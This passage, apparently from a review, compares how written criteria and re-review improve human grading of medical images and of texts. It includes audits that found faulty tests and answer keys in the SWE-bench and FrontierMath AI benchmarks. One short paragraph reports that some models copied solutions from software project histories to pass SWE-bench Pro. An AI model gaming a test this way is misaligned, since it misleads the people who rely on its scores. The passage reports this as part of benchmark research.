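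The business test shows how much the rule for combining criteria can change a result, even when the individual verdicts stay the same. With partial credit, the best of the three main models met an average of 88.4% of the criteria and the worst met 81.6%. When an output had to meet every criterion to count as a success, the same two models succeeded on 49.6% and 32.0% of questions. Patel and colleagues think partial credit is often the fairer measure for open-ended questions, where a strong answer needn't include everything the instructor listed. But for a safety check or a legal filing, one omission might make the output useless.

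Deciding what to cover is the hardest of these choices because a rubric's author can't write a criterion for a fault she hasn't thought of. Patel and colleagues note that their graders generally check only the listed criteria, so an output can make a false claim about something else without losing points. A general deduction for false statements, like those in the legal rubrics, would catch some of these errors if graders check claims outside the list.

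Having several people write a rubric doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The reviewer who merged each pair of human-written rubrics dropped any criterion that only one annotator supported. This removes personal preferences, but it can also remove an important requirement that only one annotator noticed, just as a majority vote among retina specialists can overrule the one who spotted a lesion.

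People writing a rubric would find more of the likely faults if they read some outputs first, but they might then write criteria that favour the output they prefer. They can reduce this risk by reading outputs that the graders will never see. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they checked their finished rubrics against a separate set of model outputs.

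## Does re-review find errors in the grading of AI systems?

Re-review can check a grader's verdict on a model's output, or the answer key or test behind that verdict. A wrong verdict on a translation affects only that translation, but a wrong answer in the key to a maths test counts against every model that solves the problem correctly, even if the grader follows the key carefully.

### Revising a list of translation errors

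People who grade machine translation often mark individual errors. Under one widely used system, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator highlights each error in the text, assigns it a category such as grammar or mistranslation, and rates it major or minor. A formula then turns the errors into a score, based mostly on severity. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues tested what happens when a translator starts from a finished list of errors and can delete, change or add entries.

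The study used news articles that various systems had translated from Chinese into English or from English into German. Three translators first marked the errors in each document independently. One of them, chosen at random, then revised her own list of errors, while the other two revised each other's. Translators also revised lists from two automatic systems. Nobody told them where a list had come from.

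| For every 100 errors on the list | Own list | Another translator's list | Automatic list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 11 / 10 | 25 / 21 | 29 / 25 |
| Changed | 8 / 6 | 13 / 12 | 23 / 28 |
| Kept | 81 / 83 | 62 / 67 | 48 / 48 |
| Added | 30 / 41 | 59 / 55 | 174 / 202 |

(The figures before each slash are for Chinese to English, and those after it for English to German.)

When translators revised lists of marked errors, they added more errors than they deleted, even when the lists were their own. Much of the benefit of re-review therefore seems to come from finding overlooked errors. The translators added so many errors to the automatic systems' lists partly because those lists were short. Working from scratch, the translators had marked 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems.

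Seeing an earlier list did bias some of the translators. Riley and colleagues planted false errors in one document per language pair by marking one or two words that none of the three translators had faulted and calling each a major error. On average, translators deleted 82% of these in the Chinese-to-English document and 71% in the English-to-German one, but they left 13% and 25% unchanged. A few translators greatly raised the average share left unchanged. The median translator kept 9% and 13.5%, while one kept 79%.

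These figures may understate the problem, because a competent colleague's mistake would look more plausible than a random word with a random label. A translator could also delete every planted error and still neglect the passages that the first list left unmarked.

Translation errors have no answer key, so Riley and colleagues judged the quality of the marks by agreement between people who had not seen each other's. They compared the translator who revised her own list with the two who had swapped lists. On a scale where 1 means that two people marked the same text with the same severity, agreement rose from 0.31–0.35 for the original lists to 0.36–0.39 when both sides had revised. Agreement about which of two translations was better, or whether they were equally good, rose from 53–58% to 57–66%.

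This is a more demanding test than agreement within a pair. Among the physicians who rated hospital records, discussion improved agreement within pairs but little else. The first measure may have risen partly because people who highlight more text overlap more by chance. This is less of a concern for the second measure. Neither measure can detect an error that all the translators share.

Starting from an automatic list also brought translators closer to the revised human lists than starting from scratch did, in every comparison but one, which was a tie. It took 12% less time for Chinese to English and 2% less for English to German. Riley and colleagues warn that the results might not hold with a worse automatic system or less experienced graders.

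### Screening the tests for coding problems

Software usually grades the code that models write. SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from 2023, uses faults that people reported in open-source software and programmers later fixed. A model receives the report and the software's code, and writes its own fix. Automated tests that the model can't see then check whether the fix works. But programmers wrote those tests for one solution, so a different solution can fail even if it is correct.

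OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of a task based on a user's complaint that a setting in a text-processing tool did nothing. To pass, a model had to make the software display a warning in the exact words the original programmers had chosen after a discussion that the model never saw.

OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the problems. The developers judged whether each problem's description was too vague for a fair test and whether its tests would reject valid solutions. They rated each fault from 0 to 3. Faults rated 0 or 1 were minor, and a rating of 2 or 3 meant that OpenAI should discard the problem. Developers could also report any other major fault. Before they started, they had to pass a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had already carefully rated.

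Three developers rated every problem separately, and the most severe rating counted, so a single developer could remove a problem. Like the instruction to classify doubtful breast lesions as "not atypical", this rule decides doubtful cases in a fixed direction. It removed 68.3% of the problems, and 500 of the remaining ones became a new set, SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI acknowledged that the rule would discard some sound problems, and the scores suggest that it did. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, solved 16% of the original set and 33.2% of the new one. If the 500 problems in the new set were typical of all those that passed, GPT-4o must have solved about 8% of the problems that the developers removed, so at least some of those were solvable.

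### What the developers missed

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, and progress had slowed. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. At least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests or the description.

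That share can't be applied to all 500 problems, because tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, and faulty problems will therefore be concentrated among those that models fail. If 59.4% of the whole set were faulty, o3 would have consistently passed at least 215 of the 297 faulty problems. The 82 faulty problems that the engineers found make up 16.4% of the set. The true share could be higher, because the audit left out the other 362 problems. Few of those are likely to have tests that reject correct solutions, but some could have tests that accept incorrect ones.

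The missed faults were of a type that the 2024 criteria covered. In 49 of the problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. One test required a function named "get_annotation", although the description never mentioned that name. In another 26, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. One maths problem came from a fix for three faults. The tests covered all three, but the description covered only one.

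If each of the three developers had independently missed 30% of the faulty problems, all three would have missed only 2.7% of them, or at most about 32 problems. The audit found at least 82, so either each developer missed more than 30% or they tended to miss the same ones. The 2026 engineers may also have applied a stricter standard. They had an important advantage too, because they could use o3's failures to see where to look, while the developers in 2024 presumably had to imagine which valid solutions a test might reject.

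Some of the audit's own verdicts may also be wrong. A later model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. OpenAI's explanation is that the model had seen the problems or their solutions in training. This is convincing in one case, because the model's written reasoning included a detail that appears in the software's release notes but not in the problem. In the other cases, the engineers may instead have been wrong to think the problem couldn't be solved from its description.

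OpenAI carried out both reviews, although it worked with SWE-bench's creators in 2024 and published all the developers' ratings. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models itself, also reviewed SWE-bench Verified and described its error rate as relatively low. That judgement covered the whole set, so it doesn't flatly contradict an audit of the hardest problems, but it shows that a competent outside review could leave people much too confident in the tests.

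### An audit of the replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public problems. In July 2026 it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of those problems were broken.

An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 problems. AI agents then investigated each flagged problem several times, running the tests and inspecting the surrounding software. A researcher read the agents' summaries and concluded that 200 problems (27.4% of the set) were broken. Separately, five trained software engineers reviewed each of the 286. They formed their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis, and passed disagreements on for further investigation. The engineers judged 249 problems (34.1%) to be broken.

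These percentages use the whole set as the denominator, so they avoid the difficulty with the 59.4%. But OpenAI sent only the flagged problems for close review, so the estimate assumes the other 445 are sound. Agreement between the agents and the engineers can't confirm that assumption, because both reviewed only the flagged problems. The totals also imply that the two disagreed on at least 49 of those 286 problems, and possibly on as many as 123.

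OpenAI describes no outside check of these verdicts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the software projects' histories. Such copying is a separate reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show how many of the problems are broken.

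### Correcting a mathematics test

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. A program grades each answer by comparing it with a stored one. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) wrote in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. When reviewers rechecked a random sample, they found errors in about 5% of the problems. Epoch AI later estimated that the error rate in the original release was 7%.

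In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were valid, but promised a thorough human review before it published new scores. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reported that, after the review, Epoch had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total.

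The early estimates were far too low, and the choice of problems is probably not the reason. Random sampling guards against picking unusual problems, but the estimate still leaves out any error the reviewers miss. Some of the gap may come from different definitions, since the 42% may include errors that are not fatal. Epoch had also added its hardest problems after the first estimate. Even so, the AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors about five times as often as expected from the 7% estimate.

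Outsiders can't easily check the corrections, because Epoch has made only 12 problems public. *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, a mathematics paper from 2026, lists the same figures but takes them from Epoch. OpenAI has access to many of the problems, but it would not be a disinterested reviewer, because its own models are ranked on FrontierMath.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
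| Who reviewed it | OpenAI | OpenAI | Epoch AI |
| How problems reached human reviewers | o3 often failed them | An automated filter flagged them | AI-assisted review, then human review |
| Problems with errors | At least 82 of 500 | 200 or 249 of 731 | 147 of 350 |
| Share of the whole set | At least 16% | 27% or 34% | 42% |

The differences between these shares don't show which test was worst, because the reviewers searched in different ways and counted different faults.

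### Checking only the answers marked wrong

Reviewers often start with the problems that models fail, since a test that rejects correct answers records them as failures. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an extreme example. Experts audited 152 cases from three public physics tests and attributed 148 to errors in the test or its grading software, and only four to the model. After the researchers excluded flawed questions and corrected the grading, average scores rose by 46 percentage points, to between 84.8% and 94.6%.

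An audit of failures misses wrong answers that were marked right. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. The grading software marks 150 of its right answers wrong and 50 of its wrong answers right, so its score is 70%. Reviewers then check every answer marked wrong and make no mistakes. The score rises to 85%, which is 5 points too high. The number of correct verdicts rises from 800 to 950, but the remaining 50 errors all raise the model's score.

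Such errors aren't rare. For 9.4% of the problems in the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The AI agents and the researcher who supervised them gave the corresponding verdict on only 4.1%. Reviewers who examined only failed attempts would have been much less likely to notice these gaps in the tests.

### Are the corrections right?

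The number of errors that reviewers report doesn't show how much more accurate an answer key has become. Suppose a key has 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers flag 80 of the wrong answers and 45 of the right ones. If they delete all 125 flagged problems, 20 of the remaining 875 answers are wrong. If they instead write new answers, correcting 60 of the 80 wrong ones but replacing all 45 right ones with wrong ones, 85 of the 1,000 answers are wrong.

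| | Problems left | Wrong answers left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Delete the flagged problems | 875 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Replace the flagged answers | 1,000 | 85 | 8.5% |

In either case, the reviewers could report that they had addressed errors in 12.5% of the problems. If they had wrongly flagged 72 correct answers instead of 45, replacing the answers would have left 112 wrong, more than before the review.

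Deleting problems is safer, but it can make a test easier if hard problems are deleted more often than easy ones. OpenAI checked for this in 2024 by comparing scores before and after screening on problems of similar estimated difficulty. Scores rose within the difficulty bands, most clearly in the two easiest, as expected if the screening had removed impossible problems rather than hard but solvable ones.

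FrontierMath relies much more on its corrections, since Epoch changed 135 problems and removed only 12. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrected version shows a significant increase in models' mathematical ability. Higher scores are usually weak evidence that an answer key has improved, because a more lenient key would also raise them. They are stronger evidence here because Besiroglu and colleagues designed the problems so that a guess would have less than a 1% chance of being right. If a model reaches a corrected answer by its own working, that is real evidence for the correction. But if similar models also helped the reviewers find the new answers, the evidence would be partly circular.

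Mathematicians who had no part in the review could check it directly. They could work on a random mix of changed and unchanged problems, seeing the old and new answers to the changed ones without knowing which was which. Their verdicts would show how often the corrections were right and how many errors the review had missed in the unchanged problems. The organisers could also plant some wrong answers, as Riley and colleagues did with translation errors, to see how many the mathematicians miss.

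## How do the gains for text graders compare with those for image readers, and why?

Some image readers and some text graders have improved a great deal with explicit criteria or re-review, while others have hardly improved. Where researchers measured accuracy, the last column of the table gives the share of errors removed, which is the fall in the error rate divided by the original rate. For example, the liver specialists' error rate fell from 23% to 3%, so the share removed was 20/23, or 87%.

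| Cases | What changed | Design | Measure | Before | After | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver biopsies, specialists | Stepwise criteria | Same readers, two rounds | Match with reference | 77% | 97% | 87% |
| Liver biopsies, general pathologists | Stepwise criteria | Same readers, two rounds | Match with reference | 42% | 75% | 57% |
| Breast lesions, Brazil | Written definitions and a tutorial | Same readers, two rounds | Match with reference | 60% | 77% | 43% |
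| Breast biopsies, US | Second opinion on every case | Simulation from independent readings | Match with reference | 75.3% | 81.9% | 27% |
| Oesophagus biopsies | Refined criteria and an atlas | Same readers, two rounds | Kappa | 0.35 | 0.32 | – |
| Hate speech | Full guidelines instead of personal opinion | Separate random groups | Kappa | 0.20 | 0.78 | – |
| Trials of cannabis | Extra instructions for RoB 2 | Same graders, apparently the same five trials | Kappa | −0.15 | 0.11 | – |
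| Translations | Revision of the marked errors | Same translators, before and after | Agreement on the better translation | 53–58% | 57–66% | – |
| Chat replies, code and other outputs | Human-written instead of model-written rubric | Apparently the same graders and pairs | Correct choices | 61% | 92% | 79% |
| Legal documents | Comparison instead of rubric scores | Same lawyers, different tasks | Correct pairs | 54.2% | 66.9% | 28% |
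| Legal documents | Comparison instead of rubric scores | Same lawyers, different tasks | Rank correlation | 0.150 | 0.908 | – |

The results for images and text overlap. Full guidelines greatly improved agreement about hate speech, while an atlas and a meeting did not improve agreement among the oesophagus pathologists. But the algorithm helped both groups of liver pathologists, while experienced reviewers using the elaborate RoB 2 tool had a kappa of only 0.16. In the rows for hate speech, chat replies and legal documents, "before" and "after" are two conditions that the researchers compared.

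### Why the results don't fit on one scale

Even within one experiment, which group improves more depends on the measure. In *Utility and appropriateness of the fatty liver inhibition of progression (FLIP) algorithm*, the general pathologists gained more than the specialists in percentage points (33 against 20) and kappa (0.26 against 0.12), but the specialists removed a larger share of their errors. A group that starts with few errors can remove most of them with a modest gain.

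The gain also depends on the baseline. The 79% in the test by Zhang and colleagues comes from comparing good rubrics with poor ones. Compared with overall judgement, the human-written rubrics would have removed 80% of the errors if people were right 60% of the time without a rubric, but only 47% if they were right 85% of the time.

Nobody can convert a kappa into a share of errors removed, because graders can agree on wrong answers.

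A rank correlation also depends on how many graders the researchers pool. Yang and colleagues find a moderate gap between comparison and rubric scoring when they measure single judgements (12.7 percentage points). The gap is very large when they use the same verdicts to calculate a rank correlation (0.908 against 0.150), because the correlation describes the combined verdict of all the lawyers who did a task. The percentage is therefore the relevant figure for someone who plans to ask one lawyer to choose between two memos.

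The designs also differ. Unlike the hate speech graders, the pathologists had practice by their second round. In the breast simulation, nobody actually received a second opinion. We can still check the proposed explanations for a difference between images and text, mostly by comparing results within a single study.

### Seeing a feature and interpreting it

An image reader has to find a feature before she can classify it, while a text grader has every word in front of her and mainly has to interpret the words. If this is the important difference, a checklist should help image readers more, because it can make them look for each feature but can't do a text grader's interpretation for her.

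Image readers do miss things. When the majority of general ophthalmologists disagreed with the retina specialists' consensus, the most common reason was that they had overlooked a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Kidney pathologists also agreed more on some features when they all looked at the same photograph instead of searching a whole slide.

Text graders also overlook things, even with the whole text in front of them. When professional translators reviewed their own lists of errors, they added far more than they deleted. And image readers often disagree about interpretation. The breast panel's experts differed mainly over whether a case met the criteria for a diagnosis, and specialists looking at the same crypt in a bowel polyp can disagree about whether its distortion is "unequivocal".

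A written criterion can't supply information that the image or text lacks. The dental x-rays of cadaver jaws had this problem, and a trial report may have it too if it omits why patients dropped out.

### Is there an answer outside the case?

Images have an outside reference standard more often than texts do. A surgeon can remove tissue that a radiologist saw only as a shadow, and a three-dimensional scan can reveal disease that doesn't show on a flat x-ray. For text, Yang and colleagues describe three substitutes. Researchers can measure how well graders agree, compare their verdicts with an external indicator such as examination marks, or build differences in quality into the texts.

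This helps to explain why we know more about the accuracy of image readers, but it doesn't explain differences in the gains well, because a reference standard that graders don't see can't help them grade. It doesn't fit the table very well either. The Brazilian pathologists' gain was measured against one expert's reading of the same lesions, and the reference for the liver biopsies may also have been somebody's reading of the slides. Some text also has an outside test, since a computer program either runs correctly or doesn't, although the people who write the tests often make mistakes.

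Some images also have no outside answer. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people what makes a picture of a culturally important object acceptable. Blind and low-vision people in the UK discussed a guide cane, which its user holds diagonally across the body to detect obstacles, and a braille notetaker, an electronic device for writing and reading braille. People from Tamil Nadu discussed a board game and a drum, and people from Kerala discussed a saree and a racing boat.

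The participants judged whether each picture could represent the object to the public, then listed what a good picture must show. They disagreed with one another about 33% of the pictures, so pictures can evidently be as contestable as essays. The researchers turned their comments into rubrics of yes-or-no criteria, and the rubric verdicts matched the participants' majority on more than 80% of the same pictures. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that those judgements had helped to create the rubrics, so this is a weak test.

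### How many qualities does a good text have?

Perhaps text is harder to grade because its quality has more dimensions. *ICLE++* (2026) analyses 1,006 persuasive essays with scores for overall quality and for ten separate traits. Of these traits, the persuasiveness of the argument correlates most strongly with overall quality, at 0.718, but it accounts for only about half of the variation in overall quality (0.718² ≈ 0.52). Persuasiveness is also hard to define. *A Unified Framework to Elicit Structured Feedback for Interpretable Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (2026) uses another essay collection, which has scores for 34 traits, from choosing concrete supporting material to connecting one paragraph with the next.

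However, some of the 34 traits may overlap. In *ICLE++*, the scores for sentence structure, vocabulary and technical quality tend to rise and fall together. The 34-trait system kept only the 20 traits most strongly correlated with the overall score, on the grounds that a few traits usually dominate an overall judgement and others may add noise. That seems plausible, but this selection method would also drop an important trait that graders habitually ignore.

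Medical images may look simpler than text partly because committees have simplified the criteria for reading them. The fatty liver algorithm uses three features to reach a diagnosis, but the Korean pathologists graded 12 features of the same disease. Brunt complained that the algorithm leaves out things an experienced pathologist would consider.

Some qualities of an image are also hard to list in advance. Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write rubrics for the same six objects. Its rubric for the drum omitted the black circular membrane that gives the instrument its tone. Its rubric for the notetaker required a screen, which a blind person can't use. Its rubric for the guide cane required a red band, although participants explained that red tape often indicates that the user is deaf-blind. The model-written rubric that rewarded a calculation when the user had left out the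 interest rate made a very similar mistake. In both cases, the important criterion depends on what somebody wants to do with the thing and can't be determined from its surface appearance.

Johnson and colleagues also left out criteria on which participants strongly disagreed. Their rubrics therefore cover the five to ten features that people agreed were essential, which probably makes them easier to apply than rubrics covering everything people wanted.

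### Length, general impression and the halo effect

A long text takes time to read closely, so graders may rely on its length or on a general impression. When Yang and colleagues had the weaker legal documents rewritten to be longer, lawyers' preference for the excellent documents fell from 74.4% to 42.8% over intermediate ones and from 64.2% to 45.0% over good ones.

In the original pairs, lawyers were right 64.0% of the time in the quarter with the smallest differences in length and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest, where the gap was at least 962 words. If they had been following length closely, they should have done clearly better where the better document was much longer. They may have noticed which document was longer without caring how much longer it was.

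A rubric ought to limit the influence of a grader's general impression by making her judge each criterion separately. It does this less well when there is a halo effect, in which her overall impression still influences her marks on several criteria. A teacher who loves the opening of an essay may mark its organisation and grammar generously too. Eckes and Jin (2022) note that halo effects typically arise when one person gives several scores to the same performance, which is how most rubrics work.

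Similar marks on different criteria don't prove that a grader is biased, because a student who organises an essay well may also write good sentences. Jin and Chiu (2022), in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects*, call this similarity true halo, and use "illusory halo" for similarity that comes from the grader. They developed a statistical model to separate the two.

The distinction greatly changes the numbers. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that trained graders' marks for different traits of the same essay correlated at 0.54 to 0.74. The researchers then used a model to remove the effects of the essay's general quality and the grader's severity from each mark. The remaining correlation was between 0.00 and 0.07 for one set of essays and up to 0.26 elsewhere, so most of the raw similarity seems to have come from the essays themselves. But when the researchers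 fitted the model to marks from humans and language models together, the figures for the same human graders rose to between 0.36 and 0.59. The researchers conclude that halo figures are not comparable between studies that calculate them differently.

Halo matters because it weakens the benefit of averaging several criteria. If a grader's errors on any two of k criteria have a correlation of r, the average of the k marks is only as precise as the average of

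k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

criteria with independent errors. Suppose a rubric has six criteria, and the leftover correlations are a fair estimate of r. At 0.07, the six are worth about 4.4 independent criteria. At 0.26 they are worth 2.6, and at 0.59 only 1.5. On the lowest estimates, then, halo hardly damages a rubric, and on the highest it leaves something close to an overall judgement spread over six boxes.

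Halo can also affect graders who don't work with text. *Beyond reliability* looks for it in people who score performances in simulations, and notes that there is no standard way to calculate it. A pathologist who has already decided that a biopsy shows steatohepatitis might be quicker to see ballooned cells. Comparing two pathologists' grades for ballooning wouldn't reveal this, because both may have formed the same impression.

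### Images with open criteria and text with closed ones

A criterion is more open the more a grader has to add to its wording to apply it. "Fat in more than 5% of cells" is nearly closed, while "a coherent argument" is very open. If openness matters more than the medium, graders should agree poorly on images with open criteria and well on text with closed criteria.

On the image side, Johnson and colleagues generated 50 new pictures of each object. The researcher who had led the workshops and written the rubric applied it to all 50, as did a colleague who had not worked with the participants. A picture passed only if it met every criterion.

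| Object | Agreement on pass or fail | Pictures that the rubric's author passed | Agreement if the colleague had failed every picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 64% | 40% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 88% | 8% | 92% |
| Board game | 92% | 18% | 82% |
| Drum | 94% | 10% | 90% |
| Saree | 94% | 12% | 88% |
| Racing boat | 100% | 0% | 100% |

We can't tell whether the pair applied the notetaker's rubric or the cane's more consistently, because the published figures are compatible with a kappa anywhere from −0.06 to 0.52 for the notetaker and from 0.12 to 0.35 for the cane. The notetaker's rubric seems much clearer, but the author passed only four of the 50 notetakers, so a colleague who failed every picture without looking would have matched her on 92% of them, more than the real colleague did.

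The individual criteria are more informative. The author and her colleague agreed on whether the cane had "sections that are a white color" in 88% of pictures. The colleague had taken the plural to mean at least two white sections, while the author meant any white at all, so changing the wording to "at least one section" would settle the disagreement. They agreed on whether the saree was free of "heavy embellishment" in only 58% of pictures. The author remembered from the workshops that participants liked a decorated border but objected to extra decoration on the body of the saree. Her colleague had only the written criterion and allowed no decoration anywhere.

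They still reached the same final verdict on 94% of the sarees. They must have disagreed about embellishment on 21 pictures but about the verdict on only three, so at least 18 of the disputed sarees failed on some other criterion. When most cases are bad, a rule that requires every criterion to be met can hide serious confusion about one of them. If image generators improve, more sarees will meet the other criteria, and disagreement about embellishment will affect more of the verdicts.

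Text graders show the same contrast between closed and open criteria.

| Cases and statistic | More closed | More open |
|---|---|---|
| Liver biopsies (intraclass correlation) | Percentage of cells with fat: 0.65 | "Few" or "many" ballooned cells: 0.01 |
| AI-generated pictures (agreement) | White sections on a cane: 88% | "Heavy" embellishment on a saree: 58% |
| Hate speech (kappa) | Full guidelines: 0.78 | One-sentence definition: 0.15 |
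| Student answers (alpha) | Seven emergency measures on Everest: 0.68–0.97 | Coherence, all eight tasks: 0.23–0.64 |

The rows use different statistics, so only figures within the same row can be compared. In each row, graders agreed better on the more closed criterion, for both images and text. *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* (2018) gives similar evidence from a large assessment with separate marks for content, syntax, style and structure. It estimates how far a typical mark was from the "true" one, as a percentage of the standard deviation of the marks. This error was about 70% for style and 64% for structure, but only 49% for syntax, where graders can rely on rules. It was also about 49% for content, although judging content isn't always a matter of rules.

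Closing a criterion doesn't guarantee agreement. The kidney pathologists still disagreed about areas in identical photographs, and the German medical graders still disagreed about whether students had correctly diagnosed an ear infection. Some closed criteria concern things that are hard to see. When GPT-4o applied the rubrics for the six objects, it matched the human verdict 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 46% of the time on the material of the drum's head. Johnson and colleagues think people would find the second kind of question difficult too. Fat in the liver is also easier to see than ballooning, so we can't separate the effects of openness and visibility in the first row of the table.

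The medium may still matter indirectly. Pathologists can sometimes replace a word that is open to interpretation with a measurement, as the FLIP consortium did for ballooned cells. It is much harder to think of a measurement that could replace "persuasive", the trait that tracks essay quality most closely. Text graders may gain less from written criteria on average because more of what they judge is hard to define precisely. The hate speech experiment shows that this isn't true of every text task.

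None of these studies gave the same people both image and text tasks, so the graders' training and the difficulty of the cases also vary with the medium. The workshops came closest to isolating the effect of the medium, because some of the blind and low-vision participants judged pictures from written descriptions. Participants in those workshops disagreed about 35% of the 20 pictures, compared with 32% of the 64 pictures in the Indian workshops. But the objects, rating scales and numbers of participants all differed, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

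A better experiment would give half of the graders pictures and the other half written descriptions of the same pictures. Within each half, some graders would use the criterion "no heavy embellishment" and others "no decoration except on the border". If the clearer wording raised agreement by about the same amount in both halves, the medium would have little effect on the gain. The descriptions would have to mention every visible feature, relevant or not, because otherwise their writer would have done the searching for the graders.
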